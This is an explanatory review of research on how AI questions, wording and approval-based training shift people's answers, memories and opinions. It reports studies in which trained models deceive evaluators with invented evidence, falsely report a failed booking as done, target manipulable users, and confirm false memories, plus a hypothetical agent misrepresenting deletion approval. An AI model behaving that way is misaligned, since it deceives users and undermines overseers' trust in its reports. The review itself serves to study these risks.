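| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often leaves nothing to do |

The paper introduces ParetoUD, which allows a system to influence someone only if every version of that person would find the result at least as good as having no system. This works when the versions broadly agree, but it permits only inaction when they disagree as sharply as the two Bobs do.

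A companion example suggests that a cleverer formula would not solve the problem. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores the nudge at −100. Once she has energy, she scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's scores are the same, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. No formula that takes only the scores as input can produce both outcomes. A richer description of the two cases might distinguish them, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could collect everything relevant for a system that deals with all sorts of people and subjects.

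The scores show that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if the two Bobs use the same scale, so that 100 points from one can cancel −100 from the other. If the original Bob knew how the system would add up the scores, he could protect himself by scoring the content at −10,000. The later Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and neither would ever have a reason to stop. The case is therefore weak evidence about what would be good for Bob, but much better evidence that adding up approval can reward a system for changing the person who approves.

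### The person before the question or after it

When a question changes what someone wants, their answer reflects the changed preferences. RLHF has a similar bias, because labelers judge a reply after any flattery or persuasion in it has already affected them. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare standard RLHF to the final-reward objective, although the comparison requires some generous simplifications.

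Changing preferences are hardly a concern with a question like "Which time zone should the report use?", which doesn't affect what the person wants. But a health app might ask a user who wants to sleep better, "Are you happy with how your body looks?" every evening. After a month, the user might care mostly about losing weight and give the app's diet plans top ratings. The app has done well if it is judged only by the user's present answers. Judging it only by the original goal would require it to keep giving sleep advice, even if the user now has a sound medical reason to lose weight. Only experiments can settle whether ordinary questions change people this much.

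Philosophers have debated a similar problem about nudges, which are attempts to influence choices without forcing them. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if people afterwards judge themselves better off. Richard Pettigrew objected that a nudge could meet this standard by manipulating that judgment, and proposed that people should approve of the nudge both before and after.

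Pettigrew's test also applies fairly well to questions. The app's evening question fails if the user would have refused it at the start, even if they are satisfied a month later. "Do any of your guests need step-free access?" passes, even though it may change which venue the user wants, because nearly any host would welcome the reminder. The disguised machine in the cluster changes no preferences, but it probably fails too, because few people would agree in advance to false labels when a hypothetical question would be enough.

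The test is harder to apply when asking for approval itself causes harm. For example, asking "May I ask about your divorce?" already raises the subject. Letting people rule out whole topics in advance would avoid some of this. If a person had no view beforehand, there is also no earlier preference to protect, and they could have approved at most the question itself. The test seems most useful for repeated or personal questions, which are more likely to change a person and whose effects are harder to reverse.

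### Evidence from trained models

These are toy models in which Bob has two states of mind, the cluster has two machines, and both systems know far more about the person than any real assistant does. Carroll and colleagues rightly reply that a simple example is enough to prove that an objective can fail, but it doesn't show how often real training produces such failures. Two experiments from 2024 provide some evidence, though they used models much weaker than today's.

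*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF made models better at convincing people but not noticeably more accurate. Human evaluators working under time limits accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks. The models had learned, without anyone intending it, to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple checks people tended to run.

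*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports more extreme behavior in models trained on approval from simulated users. Some models encouraged users to take drugs or commit violence when those users rewarded the encouragement. When only 2% of users could be manipulated this way, the model learned to recognize them and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. Because the users were simulated, the study can't show how many real people would reward such behavior, but the 2% result means that a small share would be enough for a model to learn it.

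Both results fit the claim that a system scored on people's approval may learn to influence those people. They fit the final-reward and myopic objectives best, because the harmful behavior in the simulated conversations appeared within one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten turns, training was unstable and the harm did not increase much, so the slow conversion of Bob remains theoretical. Neither experiment tested the covert query in the cluster example, which requires an assistant that shares the user's goals.

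One learned behavior was asking a leading question. In a booking task, the simulated users could not see that the booking tool had failed, and they gave poor ratings to a model that admitted it, so models learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Williams and colleagues give the example "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" A filter will struggle to catch such a question, since a conscientious travel agent might ask it too.

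## Experiments on how wording and options change the answers

A simulated user reacts to a leading question the way its designers made it react. To learn how wording affects real people, researchers can randomly assign them to groups, give every group the same choice, and change only how they ask about it. Judging which group answers better is harder, because usually nobody knows what the people wanted before they were asked.

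Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* by using a game whose scoring rules they set.

### A delivery game with a known score

In the game, a vehicle crosses a grid to make a delivery. Each move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. Participants learned these values by playing. They then saw pairs of short routes, mostly three moves long, and said which route in each pair they preferred.

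People who agree about the score can still disagree about the routes, because they can apply the score in different ways. One rule is to add up the points so far, which the paper calls partial return. The other is to ask how much a route has cost compared with the best possible play, which it calls regret. If r_t is the score for move t, and V(s) is the best total still obtainable from square s, then

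partial return = Σ_t r_t

regret = V(start) − (Σ_t r_t + V(end))

Suppose one route goes three squares away from the destination and picks up a coin on the third, while another goes three squares straight toward the destination. The first is ahead so far, with −2 points to the second's −3, but it has six more squares left to cover than the second and will finish 5 points behind. Under the usual RLHF formula for turning these gaps into probabilities, someone who counts points so far should pick the first route 73% of the time, while someone who minimizes regret should pick it less than 1% of the time.

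Developers have to assume one rule or the other when they train a reward model, and most assume partial return. If people actually look ahead, developers will infer the wrong rewards from their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the assumed rule more closely, whereas the usual response is to look for a more realistic model of people.

### Showing a score, teaching a rule, changing the question

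They tried three interventions, each against a control group. The first displayed a route's partial return or its regret next to the route. The second taught people to work out one of these numbers and to choose by it. The third changed only the question, which took one of these forms:

- "Which path do you prefer?" (control)
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (aimed at partial return)
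- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (aimed at regret)

To measure the effect, the researchers calculated how well each rule predicted a group's answers, given the true scores.

| What changed | People per group | Shift toward partial return | Shift toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number appeared beside each route | 39 to 43 | Significant (p < 0.01) | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| People trained in a rule | 10 | Significant (p < 0.01) | Significant (p < 0.01) |
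| People trained in a rule, then switched to a new game | 10 | Significant (p < 0.01) | None |
| Only the question | 9 | Significant but small (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

Developers can't copy the first intervention because it requires knowing a person's true scores, and anyone who knew those wouldn't need to ask. But every group answered the same question, and people used the displayed number simply because it was there, even though the researchers never told them to. An AI agent that shows an estimated saving beside one of its options could have a similar effect.

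The training was much more directive. Participants practiced with feedback and learned what to ignore. The final question also included the rule ("which path has the highest score so far?"), so this experiment tested training and wording together.

Some of the effect may also be due to who stayed in the study. The researchers discarded anyone who failed a comprehension test or preferred a route that hit a sheep. That removed 9 of 19 people from the control group, but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret. A better grasp of the game can't be the whole explanation, because training in partial return made people's answers fit the regret rule worse than the control group's.

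People didn't have to agree with a rule to follow it. On a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), those trained in partial return rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on average, and those trained in regret rated theirs at 6.3. They also answered "can't tell" for only 3 of 500 pairs, while the control group did so for 27. Training gave people an answer where they might otherwise have had none, which is convenient for a developer but makes people look more decisive in the data than they were.

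The evidence about wording alone is thin. The wording "better decision-making" made almost no difference (p = 0.685), perhaps because people in the control group already tended to judge routes that way. "Better immediate outcomes" did shift the answers, but the statistical test compared individual answers rather than people. Each of the nine people in the group gave about fifty answers, so one or two with unusual habits could account for much of the effect. The researchers also discarded the data from 33 of the 60 participants.

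A follow-up experiment with ten people per group added tunnels to the grid that sent the vehicle to a random exit. A good decision could now turn out badly, so judging a route by its decisions could give a different answer from judging it by its results. The researchers wrote the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider the results. It had no significant effect in that direction, but it significantly shifted answers toward judging the decisions. The question about decision-making, which was meant to cause that shift, had no significant effect.

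With so few people and several comparisons, chance may explain this. Still, the researchers had chosen their wordings with some care, and had held a ranked-choice vote for the earlier experiment. If specialists can't reliably predict which way a question will shift people's answers, a developer can't assume a question is neutral just because nobody meant it to influence them.

Training also required more effort from people. In one experiment, participants learned a rule in the delivery game and then applied it to a new game about a spaceship. Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning regret, the harder rule, and then a second game tired people. Those trained in regret reported more difficulty focusing (2.4 on a seven-point scale, against 1.2) and less skill at working out the number (4.6 against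 6.0).

But 2.4 is near the "very easy" end of the scale, so these reports are better evidence that the rule was hard to apply than that people were exhausted. The control group's answers also already fit the regret rule well, which left little room for improvement.

### Answers without an opinion behind them

The players in these experiments could consult a score, but a labeler rating the harmfulness of a request has no score and may not have an opinion either. Ghafouri and colleagues place answers on a spectrum according to how much they reveal about a person's values. Non-attitudes, which reflect no opinion at all, are at one end. Constructed preferences come next, and genuine preferences are at the other end. Genuine preferences stay much the same over time and across wordings, and they predict what people do. An answer can also be a measurement artifact, for example if the person misread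 the task.

The examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, and it is hard to imagine what preference those ratings could express. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That change is easier to understand, since such a reply can seem balanced one day and evasive the next. A third person gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that just repeated the user's message, presumably because they hadn't read it properly the first time.

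Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical replies from the same model ratings that differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. They assumed nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude. Because they looked only at inconsistent ratings, the figures don't show how common non-attitudes are in the data as a whole.

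Survey researchers ran into the same problems decades before RLHF. In the research that Ghafouri and colleagues review, Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their earlier answers. Jon Krosnick later argued that people without an opinion may answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the distribution of answers. A forced choice, like the one on Anthropic's early scale without a midpoint, makes people without an opinion indistinguishable from those who have one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offered a "can't tell" option and then deleted those answers, which keeps guesses out of the data but also removes the evidence that people were unsure.

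The form of a question can reverse the answer. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people may choose option A over option B, yet rate B higher when they score the two separately. A developer who collects comparisons could therefore train a different reward model from one who collects ratings, even with the same labelers and replies. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people choose differently when a 90% survival rate is described as a 10% mortality rate.

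The order of the replies also affects the answers, which a developer can easily check by swapping them. If a labeler picks the left-hand reply both times, the choice was about position. Randomizing the order keeps this habit from favoring either reply across the dataset, but the individual answers remain uninformative.

Agreement bias is the tendency to say yes to a statement whatever its content. The standard check is to give half of the respondents the opposite statement. The developer of a shopping assistant could have it ask half of its users "You would prefer the faster option, right?" and the other half "You would prefer the cheaper option, right?" If most people in both groups say yes, they are mostly agreeing with the assistant rather than stating a preference.

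### Scattered answers and shifted answers

A change of wording can push answers in a particular direction, or it can just make individual answers less reliable. PluriHarms, the dataset with the two requests about a nuclear reactor's safety systems, contains examples of both. About a hundred people rated its requests.

Another pair of equivalent requests asked how to find weaknesses in an app. The first version described a "security researcher" and the second came from someone "studying penetration testing". About 22% of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, but the differences canceled out across raters, so the averages were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3). For the reactor requests, about 24% of raters gave scores that far apart, and the average also fell from 79.6 to 64.7, a shift that adding more raters wouldn't correct.

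One researcher judged the two reactor requests equivalent, but they may not be, since "ignoring alarms" may sound more reckless than the other version's technical phrasing. These pairs also varied the material people rated rather than the question about it, so they are only indirect evidence about how an AI system should phrase its questions.

Ghafouri and colleagues ran their own small survey to look for the same effect, with 15 people and two pairs of reworded requests. The average ratings shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the shift was statistically significant for one of them. Only two participants, about 13%, changed a rating by 15 points or more. These figures seem inconsistent, because such a large average shift is hard to produce if nearly everyone moved by less than 15 points. The survey also didn't repeat any request with identical wording, so it can't show how much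 ratings vary when the wording stays the same. The researchers say they did not design it as a controlled experiment.

Their most striking result comes from simulated panels of five people who labeled each request as harmful or not by majority vote. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the label for 18.6% of requests. The detailed results list 17 reversals when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Removing half of the raters at random would also reverse some close votes, but they don't report how many.

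The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average than those of the less consistent half. The paper's abstract describes this difference as a shift caused by filtering, but the analysis reports it as the gap between the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, removing one would move the overall average by only about half as much.

It is also unclear whether the stricter raters really were more reliable. The researchers measured inconsistency within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with the ratio

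inconsistency = (variance of a person's ratings within the theme) / (expected variance for a random set of requests that the person rated)

A low ratio counts as consistent. But requests within a theme are not equally harmful, so a rater who gives 100 to everything about self-harm will look perfectly consistent, and one who carefully separates a worried parent's question from a dangerous one will look less so. A developer who used this filter might remove thoughtful raters along with careless ones, and removing either kind would leave stricter labels. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

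### Questions that come with the system's own guess

AI systems often show people their own answer and ask whether it is right. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied how well people judge such answers. They told 192 participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Each person answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The model's answer was right for three of the four.

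Participants first gave the probability that each answer was correct, then questioned the model in a chat and gave a new probability. Before the chat, half of them also read arguments a model had written for each answer. The other half read no prepared arguments, although the model could argue for its own guess when they asked.

Both groups moved toward the model's guess, but those who read both arguments moved less. Based on the average shifts, someone who started undecided would end up about 74% confident in the model's guess after reading both arguments, compared with about 83% after the chat alone.

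Moving toward a source that is usually right is sensible, so the shift alone doesn't prove bias. The 192 cases where the model was wrong, one per participant, are more revealing. People reached the right answer in only 72 of them. Those who had read both arguments did better in these cases, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the chat. In another 40, people noticed contradictions in the model's statements or pieced the answer together from them.

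Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Participants as a whole were right 71% of the time after the chat, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's guess. Those who had read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities on average. When a model is right three times out of four, trusting it strongly helps on most questions, and skepticism helps only on the rest. That skepticism may still be worthwhile for an overseer whose job is to catch the rare serious mistake.

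In the second study, people had more time and better tools. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written. The list didn't help, as those who had it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

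Both studies used old models. A newer model would probably contradict itself less often, which would remove one of the main clues that successful participants relied on. A simple precaution is to ask for a person's own view before showing them the system's guess. Recchia and colleagues cite this delay as one proposed remedy for confirmation bias, but their studies didn't test it. All participants gave their own answer first, and most still moved a long way toward the model's.

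A system can also influence its overseers' recorded answers without offering an opinion. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that when a model writes the options, the labels can reflect the model's biases even though the raters do not favor those biases.

### When shaping an answer is defensible

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend their interventions by arguing that they don't change people's underlying values. On this view, people already know what they care about, and a better question only changes how they turn it into an answer. This is plausible for the delivery game. The researchers had taught everyone the same scores, which didn't depend on how the question was asked, and a test after the comparisons checked that the participants whose data they kept still understood the game.

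Systems trained on answers to either reworded question in the original game drove near-optimally more often than systems trained on answers to the control question. In the same game, training people in partial return made their answers match the assumed rule much better, but the systems that learned from those answers drove worse. The researchers attribute this to a technical limit on what can be learned under that rule. So making people's answers fit the model that the algorithm uses doesn't guarantee better data.

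There is a good argument for asking narrow questions, as long as the developer treats the answers as narrow too. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" is a clear question, and an algorithm that treats the answer as a judgment about immediate outcomes interprets it correctly. Recording the answer as an overall preference is a mistake. For example, a labeler who says that one response is more polite has not said that it is better, and a reward model trained as if they had would learn to favor politeness over accuracy.

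The defense is much weaker for constructed preferences, because the labeler has no fixed preference before being asked. Someone who rates a request about reactor controls may never have thought about the subject. A developer who rewords the question until the ratings fit the reward model would be choosing the labelers' opinion. By contrast, a labeler who knows that a reply gets a date wrong is unlikely to change their mind because the question is worded slightly differently.

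Openness also matters. The people trained in partial return knew the rule they were following and could say that they only half agreed with it. Those who saw a reworded question could not know that other people had seen a different one. This is normal and harmless in an experiment about a delivery van, but in a real labeling project it would deny labelers the chance to object that the question leaves out what they consider most important.

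Information that people receive before a question can also change their answers, and sometimes it should. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is better for an excellent driver and much worse for a clumsy one. A labeler who overestimates how well the car drives may therefore teach it to take the short road, where it could drive off the cliff.

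To test whether such beliefs affect people's answers, they showed some participants a video of a self-driving car behaving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. All three groups then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who had seen the crash favored caution more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. Each group had 46 people after exclusions. The analysis used only the answers people gave with extremely high confidence, so it provides little evidence about those who were unsure.

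Dandekar and colleagues distinguish "truthful calibration" from manipulation by whether the video represents how the car actually drives. Showing labelers a fair sample of its driving gives them information they need, even if it changes their answers. Hiding the crashes to win their approval for faster driving exploits their trust. Both could shift the answers by the same amount, so to tell them apart, someone has to compare what the labelers saw with how the car drives, as well as measure the shift.

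A coding agent that asks permission to delete files might add, "These files are temporary, and no other program uses them." This may make approval more likely, but it also helps the user decide if it is true and the agent has left out nothing important. If the agent hasn't checked, or doesn't mention that one of the files is the only copy of last month's accounts, the statement misleads the user into approving.

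## Experiments on whether questions change memory, behavior and preferences

Researchers test whether a question changes people, and not just their recorded answers, by measuring their memories, opinions or behavior afterwards and comparing the results with those of people who were asked a different question or none.

### Broken glass that was never there

This research goes back to two experiments in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (Loftus and Palmer, 1974). In the first, 45 students watched seven short films of traffic accidents and estimated how fast the cars were going when they "hit", "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped into" or "contacted" each other, with the verb varying between students. The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour with "smashed into" and 31.8 with "contacted", and the other verbs fell in between. The estimates hardly depended on the real speeds,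 averaging 37.7 for a staged crash at 20 miles per hour, and 39.7 and 36.1 for two crashes at 40.

The verb may have changed the students' answers without changing their memory of the accident. A student unsure whether to answer 30 or 40 could have chosen the number that better fit the verb. To test this, the second experiment showed 150 students a film of one accident. Fifty then answered the "smashed" question, fifty answered the "hit" question, and fifty were not asked about speed. A week later, all of them were asked whether they had seen broken glass, although the film showed none. Sixteen of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of the group not asked about speed.

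The "smashed" group had also given higher speed estimates, and students with higher estimates were more likely to report glass. But the verb still mattered among students whose estimates were similar. Of those who had guessed 6 to 10 miles per hour, 27% of the "smashed" group reported glass, compared with 9% of the "hit" group. Loftus and Palmer suggest that people merge what they saw with information from the question, until they can't tell which source a detail came from.

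A student might also remember the word "smashed", reason that a smash breaks glass, and tick "yes" without picturing any. The experiment can't rule this out, but the report is false either way. The milder word "hit" did no visible harm, since that group answered about as accurately as the students who never estimated a speed.

Other researchers have struggled to reproduce the verb's effect. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (*When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, 2024) showed 1,204 people a nine-second clip and found no overall difference in speed estimates between "smashed" and "hit", or even between "smashed" and "contacted". The verb didn't affect ratings of damage and injury either. They list three earlier studies that also found no effect.

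In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Holmes and colleagues found that people who wrote shorter descriptions of the accident were more likely to be influenced by the verb. A single word may matter more when someone remembers little. The researchers didn't bring people back after a week to ask about broken glass, so their study neither confirms nor refutes that result. Zwaan's *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope* describes a new attempt to replicate the original study.

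Questions and statements that contain a false detail have a better record of changing memory reports than the word "smashed", which exaggerates something that did happen. In a 1978 study by Loftus and others, *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory*, the false detail concerned a road sign. *The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, including Loftus, 2025) repeated the study, and misled participants again reported the correct sign less often than others did.

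### A chatbot that confirms the mistake

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether misleading questions create more false memories when an AI asks them. The researchers showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery, then had them play Pac-Man for the same length of time. A quarter of the participants got no misleading questions. The rest answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading, from a survey, a scripted chatbot or a generative chatbot that ran on GPT-4.

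One misleading question asked about a security camera outside the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. Another mentioned "the robber with the tattoo", although no robber had one. Each question includes a false detail but asks about something else, so a person can answer "no" without correcting that detail.

All participants then took a memory test with direct questions, such as whether they had seen the robbers arrive by car or had seen a tattoo. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely no") to 7 ("definitely yes"), and the researchers counted any answer above 4 on the five key items as a false memory. Participants took the same test again a week later.

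| Who asked the misleading questions | False memories out of five, same day | False memories out of five, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.54 (10.8%) | 1.02 (20.4%) |
| Survey | 1.08 (21.6%) | 1.46 (29.2%) |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 (26.8%) | 1.42 (28.4%) |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 (36.4%) | 1.84 (36.8%) |

The percentages are shares of the five possible false memories, although the paper sometimes describes them as shares of users. On the first day, the generative chatbot produced significantly more false memories than any other condition. The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey, so the chat window by itself had little effect.

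A week later, the generative chatbot group still had significantly more false memories than the group that nobody had misled, but not significantly more than the other two groups. Its number of false memories had barely changed, while the unmisled group's had nearly doubled. Before the second test, the unmisled group had encountered the car and the tattoo only in the first test. People may have forgotten the video and guessed "yes" more often, or the first test's plain questions may have planted false memories. The researchers would have needed a group that took only the later test to separate these explanations.

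The likely mechanism is a false premise followed by confirming feedback. Chan and colleagues instructed the generative chatbot to tell people that their answers fit the evidence when they accepted a false detail and didn't fit when they resisted it. When one participant said "yes" to the question about the camera, the chatbot said this was correct, repeated that the robbers had come by car, suggested that the camera had probably filmed the car, and praised the participant's attention to detail. Another participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, but later reported having seen one after the chatbot replied that this answer didn't match its records and that a tattoo would have been easy to miss.

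Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which confirming feedback and repeated suggestions each increased false memories. Their own chatbot confirmed, repeated and embellished the false details together, so the experiment can't show which of these contributed most to the false memories. Participants also believed they were talking to a police chatbot, which gave it some authority.

People in the generative group also scored about twice as high as the unmisled group on confidence in their false memories. But this score partly counts the false memories again. Each false memory scores at least 1 for confidence, so an average below 1, like the unmisled group's 0.475, must include zeros for people who had none.

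Developers don't normally instruct an assistant to mislead witnesses, so we can learn little about everyday use from these rates. But an assistant can start from a false premise by mistake, and it could then confirm the user's answer, because language models tend to agree with users. Suppose a coding agent asks, "When you approved deleting the old backups, did you mean March as well?" The user never approved any deletion but answers "yes, March too", and the agent replies, "Right, as you said earlier." The user may then believe they gave permission. Chan and colleagues tested memories of strangers in a video, though, and people may remember their own decisions better.

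### Asking people what they will do

The question-behavior effect is a change in how likely people are to do something after someone asks them about it. In one study, 26% of students who had answered a question about their intention to exercise reported exercising two months later, compared with 14% of those who hadn't. However, people who have declared an intention may report acting on it because they want to appear consistent.

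Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests of the effect from 35 articles. They measured its size as the difference between group averages in units of standard deviation:

d = (average with the question − average without it) / standard deviation

The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations. If behavior followed a bell curve, a random person from the questioned group would do more of it than a random person from the other group about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Wood and colleagues included only published studies, and journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect, so the true effect is probably smaller.

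Later evidence from health research points to a smaller effect. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) pooled 43 randomized trials with about 104,000 people and found an average effect of 0.06, which corresponds to about 52% instead of 57%. It also found signs of publication bias. The average effect was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero, in the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, and 0.09 in the other 37.

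That result seems to fall just short of a refutation, because the 22 trials with the lowest risk of bias by the review's other criteria averaged 0.07, with an interval that excluded zero. About two-thirds of the people in the preregistered trials came from one trial on bowel cancer screening, in which researchers mailed a questionnaire and then checked who took the test. In mailings like this, researchers often count everyone they wrote to, including people who never answered, so the result measures the effect of sending a question rather than answering it. People usually answer an assistant's question during a conversation, so the effect could be larger there, though these trials don't show that it is.

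Nobody has firmly established why the effect occurs. A question might bring a person's attitude to mind, make them uncomfortable about the gap between their intentions and their past behavior, or lead them to rehearse the action mentally. In their review, Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these explanations, but they found larger effects for behavior that is easy or socially desirable, and among students. In a commentary on that review, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) judge the case for using such questions in public health to be "currently limited".

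Asking people about a risky behavior might encourage it. Some researchers recommended avoiding such questions after studies found that people who answered questions about illegal drugs later used more of them. Other studies found the opposite. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* cites one in which questions about drinking reduced alcohol consumption by 18% a year later.

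In the pooled data, asking people about risky behavior has little average effect on that behavior. Wood and colleagues found smaller effects for riskier behavior. Miles and colleagues put the average effect at 0.03 for drinking, based on eight trials with about 7,800 people, and at −0.07 for sexual behavior. Neither differed significantly from zero. These averages give a health assistant little reason to avoid asking adults how much they drink, but they could still hide harm to a small group, and they don't measure whether a sensitive question upsets someone.

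### Five minutes of questions from a language model

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, looked for changes in preferences and found none. The study mainly tested whether GPT-4 could learn what people want by asking them. Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like.

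Some participants spent five minutes answering the model's yes-or-no questions, others answered its open-ended questions for the same time, and others judged specific cases it gave them, also for five minutes. Another set of participants spent up to five minutes describing their preferences in writing, without questions from the model. Everyone then judged the same set of new cases.

Li and colleagues checked whether the model had shifted people's preferences. For each case, they compared the share of "yes" answers among people who had answered the model's questions with the share among people who had written a description. If the model had made people more tolerant of theft, for example, more of the first group should have approved of it. A graph of the results showed that the two groups' shares were close to equal.

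This is some evidence against large shifts in a consistent direction. But most combinations of method and subject had only about 30 participants, and those on email addresses had as few as 19. Even with all three kinds of questioning combined, a gap of 20 percentage points on a single case could arise by chance when comparing about 90 people with 30. Opposite changes would also cancel out. If a question about hungry children made some people more tolerant of theft, and one about struggling shopkeepers made others less tolerant, the shares could stay the same.

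The comparison group had also been thinking about the subject, and writing down a preference may shape it as much as answering questions does. Li and colleagues didn't measure anyone's views beforehand. They tested people only once, immediately after a short session on subjects that most people probably don't feel strongly about.

Other results suggest that many participants were still forming their preferences. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". People who described their taste in articles rated how well they had covered it at 5.3 out of 7, but at 3.9 after seeing the test cases. Those who talked to the model also rated how far it had raised issues they hadn't considered, and these ratings were higher for theft and email addresses than for articles. A new consideration can change individual answers without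 changing the group's average.

Li and colleagues measured effort by asking people to rate how mentally demanding the task had been, from 1 to 7. People generally found answering the model's questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less so, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge an example. They could skip questions that were too broad or made them uncomfortable. One rating after five minutes is decent evidence that a short interview is easy, but it doesn't measure the fatigue of someone who answers such questions all day.

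### A conversation with no assigned stance

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) measured opinions before and after a conversation. They asked 616 people in Britain to give their view of feminism on a scale from 0 (it had not gone far enough) to 10 (it had gone too far). Some then talked aloud for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. The researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, maintain that it had gone too far, or simply discuss the subject. A control group recorded their own views without talking to a model.

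Compared with the control group, people who talked to the model arguing "not far enough" moved 0.96 points toward that position on an 11-point scale, and people who talked to the one arguing "too far" moved 0.38 points the other way. People who talked to the model without an assigned stance also moved 0.37 points toward "not far enough" (p = 0.011). This 0.37-point shift is small, but reflection alone is unlikely to explain it, because the control group also expressed their views.

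A model's responses can reflect a point of view even when it has no assigned stance. In 73% of these conversations, the model introduced facts, statistics or examples that the user hadn't mentioned. It did so in 98% of the conversations where it argued "not far enough", the position that also produced the largest shift.

Frantzi and colleagues also recorded whether the model asked questions that took a premise for granted. These were more common when it argued "too far" than when it argued "not far enough", but the "too far" conversations changed opinions less, so leading questions were probably not the main cause of the shifts. The researchers did not vary the questions independently of the arguments, so they could not measure the questions' effect.

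Flattery doesn't seem to explain the shifts either. Nearly all the conversations contained it, and opinions didn't change significantly more or less in the few that didn't. But people who were flattered rated the model as more persuasive and more in agreement with them, so users' impressions are a poor guide to how much a conversation has influenced them.

The study covered one model and one topic, on which people may hesitate to voice unpopular views, and measured opinions only immediately afterwards. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) provides broader evidence. In this study, 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six models, none of which had been told to persuade anyone. Most participants discussed policy proposals, while a control group talked about travel. The policy conversations shifted people's views significantly more than the travel conversations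 did, and the effect was similar for all six models.

Those shifts also tended to resemble how citizens' opinions change when they discuss the same proposals with one another and with experts. Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the influence was beneficial. The resemblance is some evidence for that, but different processes can lead to the same opinion, and unlike the citizens' discussions, the conversations with models did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

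### What makes a question change a person

Of the ways a question can create false memories, a false premise has the best support. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, even the plain survey, with no feedback or conversation, doubled the number of false memories on the same day. An interviewer can avoid the problem by asking "How did the robbers arrive?", which doesn't suggest an answer. An AI agent can check its log before it mentions something the user supposedly said. The evidence that loaded verbs also create false memories is much weaker, because larger studies have failed to find even their immediate effect on speed estimates.

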